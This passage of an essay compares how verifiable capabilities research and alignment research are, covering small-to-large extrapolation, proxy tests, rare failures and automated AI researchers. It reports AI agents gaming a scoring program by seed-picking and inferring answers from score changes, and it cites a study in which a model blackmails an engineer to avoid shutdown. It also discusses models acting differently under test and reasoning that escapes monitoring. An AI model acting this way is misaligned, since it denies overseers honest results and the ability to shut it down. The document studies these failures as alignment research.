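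The stakes also differ, because a developer can retry a training run ruined by a mistake, but may not discover a mistake in the argument that a powerful system is safe until the system has done serious harm.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute make a similar comparison. They write that capabilities researchers aim for properties that are generally easy to measure, so those researchers can train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model will take harmful actions, but they can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to do so. They rely instead on proxies such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal signals and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the proxies imply about the deployed model.

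Combining the proxies is also difficult. Suppose five tests would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes them all fail, they all miss it at least once in 20. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared flaws to be common, because AI research agents have the same weights and training data, and different studies rest on the same assumptions.

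Capabilities researchers have a related problem because separately measured gains overlap, but they can train a model with all the changes and measure the total gain. Nobody can measure a model's safety that directly. In an August 2026 announcement, Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", although benchmarks exist for common failures such as deception.

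### The objection in steps

The evidence on scaling suggests an objection to this supposed advantage:

1. Small tests can give the wrong answer about a large model.
2. Only a test near frontier scale settles the matter.
3. Very few organizations can run one.
4. Most capabilities claims are therefore unverified when researchers make them, just as alignment claims are.

Small tests do mislead, but they are better at finding the direction of an effect than its size. In Tencent's replication, every modification that finished training at the larger size had an effect in the same direction as in the small test. In DataDecide, comparing small models usually identified the better dataset. These results cover only modest increases in scale, and small tests will usually miss gains that appear only in large models. However, repeating a small test is often enough to expose a false gain.

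Some claims can be verified without a near-frontier test. For example, a well-tuned AdamW run at 100 million parameters is enough to check whether a new optimizer is twice as fast as AdamW at that size. Predicting that the optimizer will save 20% of the computation in a frontier run requires extrapolation, which larger tests reduce but don't eliminate. Some problems also become visible only in large models, as the reasoning deficits in MiniMax's hybrid model apparently did.

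It is certainly true that few organizations can run such a test, since a single run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $210 million.

The conclusion then holds for most claims that a modification will help at frontier scale, but an unverified claim may still be verifiable. A weather forecast is unverified when a forecaster issues it, and forecasters have become good partly because they can compare every forecast with the next day's weather. Capabilities researchers have a harder time checking their predictions because the frontier-scale result may come months later, at another company.

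### Cost, delay, access and whether a test exists

"Easy to verify" can mean that a test is cheap, that it produces a result quickly, that many people can run it, or that a decisive test exists. The table applies these meanings to a typical question from each field.

| | Does this pretraining change help at frontier scale? | Will this model avoid serious harm once deployed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Low for most proxy tests, once the model exists |
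| Delay | Weeks or months of training | Hours or days for a proxy; the real answer comes after deployment |
| Access | A few companies | The developer before release, more people afterwards |
| Decisive test | Train the model with and without the change | None that is safe to run |

The evidence on scaling suggests that capabilities research is harder to verify than the simple picture of training a model and reading off the score, because testing is more expensive, takes longer and is open to fewer people. The decisive test, training a model at frontier scale, is still possible, and laboratories already pay for part of it because they train large models to sell anyway.

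Alignment research may even be quicker and less expensive to test than capabilities research. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computation. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 look for training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Nobody could test 50 new architectures on a production model in that time, because each would need its own pretraining run.

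This advantage depends on applying the method after pretraining. Carlsmith points out that if ordinary pretraining produced models that scheme against their developers, researchers might have to experiment with pretraining itself. Alignment experiments could then become as expensive as tests of a new architecture.

Quick tests also don't directly measure how a model behaves in deployment, which is what people care about. The score came from Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving. Chen and colleagues describe their evaluations as only proxies for misalignment in deployment. They also did not test whether the improvements last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

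Rare failures are a further difficulty. Pretraining loss is an average, so a moderate sample of text is enough to measure it well. But a model that causes a disaster once in a million tasks will look perfect in almost any test. If it fails in a share p of situations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, a tester therefore needs about 3/p trials without a failure, or about three million trials for a rate of one in a million. The trials are informative only if the test situations resemble real use and the model behaves the same way when it is being tested. More computation allows more trials, but it can't guarantee either condition.

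### What a large training run leaves unchecked

The objection still has some force, because a laboratory's final training run tests many changes at once, unlike the controlled comparison in the table. Suppose that a developer combines ten modifications, each with an expected compute-equivalent gain of 1.2. If the gains multiply, the total should be 1.2^10, or 6.2, but the total estimated from the finished model is only 4.3. It could be that two of the changes do nothing, that nine work as expected while the tenth cancels the gain from one of them, or that all ten help but their effects overlap. Each explanation fits the same total, and telling them apart would take more large runs.

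A successful run can hide a mistake. GPT-3 was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on, but its scores gave little reason to suspect this because they were much better than those of earlier models.

Benchmarks can also miss side effects. In their main experiments, on small open models, Chen and colleagues rejected any alignment method that significantly lowered scores on three capability tests. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as significant. The best method lowered scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, in all ten runs. In five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points, and all five passed. Customers might well notice a decline that large. This is easy to fix, because using four times as many questions would roughly halve the margin of error.

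Automated research adds another problem, because AI agents learn from tests that researchers can run thousands of times. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents trained for human approval will make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. By the same reasoning, an agent rewarded for results in small models will tend to be left with mistakes that tests on small models can't detect. The Auto-Research Arena programs that won ten-minute tests but lost hour-long ones are a mild example.

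Agents also cheat on numerical scores. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score highest. Others changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct answers from changes in the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The agents were working on an alignment problem, but they could use the same tricks on any score, including one for capabilities. A clear metric therefore makes research easy to verify only if someone also prevents agents from gaming it.

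### Why imperfect tests are still useful

Inexpensive tests still have value. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 ideas would help at frontier scale, and a test correctly classifies 80% of the good ideas and 80% of the bad ones. The table shows what happens if a laboratory retests the surviving ideas at two larger scales, with the same accuracy each time.

| | Good ideas left | Bad ideas left | Share that are good |
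|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After the first test | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| After the second | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| After the third | 51 | 7 | 88% |

The laboratory loses about half of its good ideas, but most of the ideas it keeps are useful, so it can make steady progress without being certain about each one.

The calculation assumes that the three tests make independent mistakes, which is too optimistic. If all the test models are too shallow to reveal an instability, the second and third tests will repeat the first one's error. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem of correlated evidence in alignment research. In capabilities research, however, the developer eventually trains the large model. If it diverges or scores badly, the developer learns that the smaller tests all missed the same problem, and can use that knowledge in choosing the next set of ideas.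 A laboratory can also train its agents with rewards based partly on results at larger scales.

A failed frontier run is expensive, but the developer can often restart from a saved checkpoint, as Google did with PaLM. An undetected harmful modification may waste 5% or even 30% of the computation, but the company can remove it from the next model. Capabilities researchers can therefore tolerate a rate of undetected errors that would be alarming in a safety assessment.

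### Alignment methods also fail to transfer

Alignment researchers also develop many methods on small models and hope that they will work on large ones. Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (trained strong model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

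If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% when trained on correct answers, then a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

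The researchers then tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. This idea had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models and was not the one that had scored 0.97. On the production model it raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise.

As with many failed replications of architectures, we can't tell from this trial whether the idea or the implementation was at fault. The method starts from the untrained model's preference between two answers, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to be useful. Wen and colleagues tried only one way of eliciting the preferences and suspect it was a poor one. The data also changed along with the model, so the model's size may not have caused the failure.

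Experiments on small models can make good alignment ideas look ineffective too. The agents' attempts to use reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models, and so did methods that teach a model through examples in its prompt. Wen and colleagues think that both might work on more capable models. If so, developers relying on small experiments would wrongly reject them, just as they could have rejected multi-token prediction.

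Other alignment methods have transferred well, including those that Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents found in short runs on small models. Scoring each method on several benchmarks probably helped, since a search that used only one did not produce a result that generalized. So the record in alignment is mixed, much like that in capabilities, and it covers a similarly small range of sizes.

### Transfer to new situations

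Alignment methods also have to work in situations that differ from the ones in training, and a larger model does not solve that problem. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved:

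| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets look equally good on this test, but the model trained on advice did better in a broader automated audit. Training on cases like the test had not reduced misbehavior on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on such cases and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect but removes little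 of it.

Their comparison is also good news for alignment, because it shows that researchers can distinguish a narrow fix from a broader one if they hold back a sufficiently different test. But the broader audit is also a proxy, and two methods that look equal on both the original test and the audit might still differ in a third kind of situation.

The same training can also affect different models differently. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were earlier trained on different documents about how they should behave. A developer who tests a fine-tuning method on one model therefore can't assume that it will teach the next model the same values.

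Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which adds to concern that developers will catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. Researchers can measure pretraining loss the same way at every model size, but one of the main tools for checking alignment may become less reliable as models improve.

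### Does a shared problem narrow the gap?

If scaling makes both fields equally harder to verify, capabilities research is still easier to verify than alignment research. Researchers in both fields have to extrapolate from small models to large ones. Capabilities researchers can eventually check the result, but alignment researchers also have to extrapolate from tests to real use, where a wrong answer could be disastrous.

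The gap could still narrow if scaling slowed capabilities research more than alignment research, which is plausible for pretraining methods. If AI agents proposed thousands of new architectures a month, a lab could still test only a few combinations at full size each year, while alignment researchers could try dozens of fine-tuning methods on every new model. But Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. They expect harder alignment failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. Capabilities researchers can also make progress with faster kernels and better reinforcement learning, which don't require a new pretraining run.

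Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the problems that capabilities and alignment research share. That reassurance is limited for scaling. A lab that could perfectly predict large runs from small ones would know which architecture to use, and might know which alignment methods keep their benchmark scores in larger models, but it still wouldn't know whether those scores predict what the model does when nobody is testing it.

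### Who loses the advantage

At frontier laboratories, capabilities research keeps most of its advantage in being easier to verify. These laboratories can run experiments at 10^24 FLOP, compare the predictions with their own final runs, and see how customers use the resulting models. They are less certain about individual changes than about finished models, but they can build a better model without knowing exactly which changes helped.

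The verification advantage of capabilities research is much smaller for outsiders. When a university group publishes a new optimizer, neither the group nor its readers can check whether it would help at frontier scale. When a company says that its AI agents found a modification that made its latest model 10% more efficient to train, outsiders can't compare that training run with a matching one without the modification. They have to reason from small experiments, the developer's statements and its later choices, so their position is closer to that of alignment researchers than the phrase "number go up" implies.

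Outsiders can still measure what a released model can do, even if they can't tell which ideas made it better. A government can test the model directly, but it would need the laboratories' internal comparisons to learn how fast AI agents are improving the methods used to build models.

The same distinction applies to AI agents. An agent inside a frontier laboratory can have its best ideas tested on a series of larger models, but one with a single GPU faces the same limits as a student with the same hardware, however good its ideas are.
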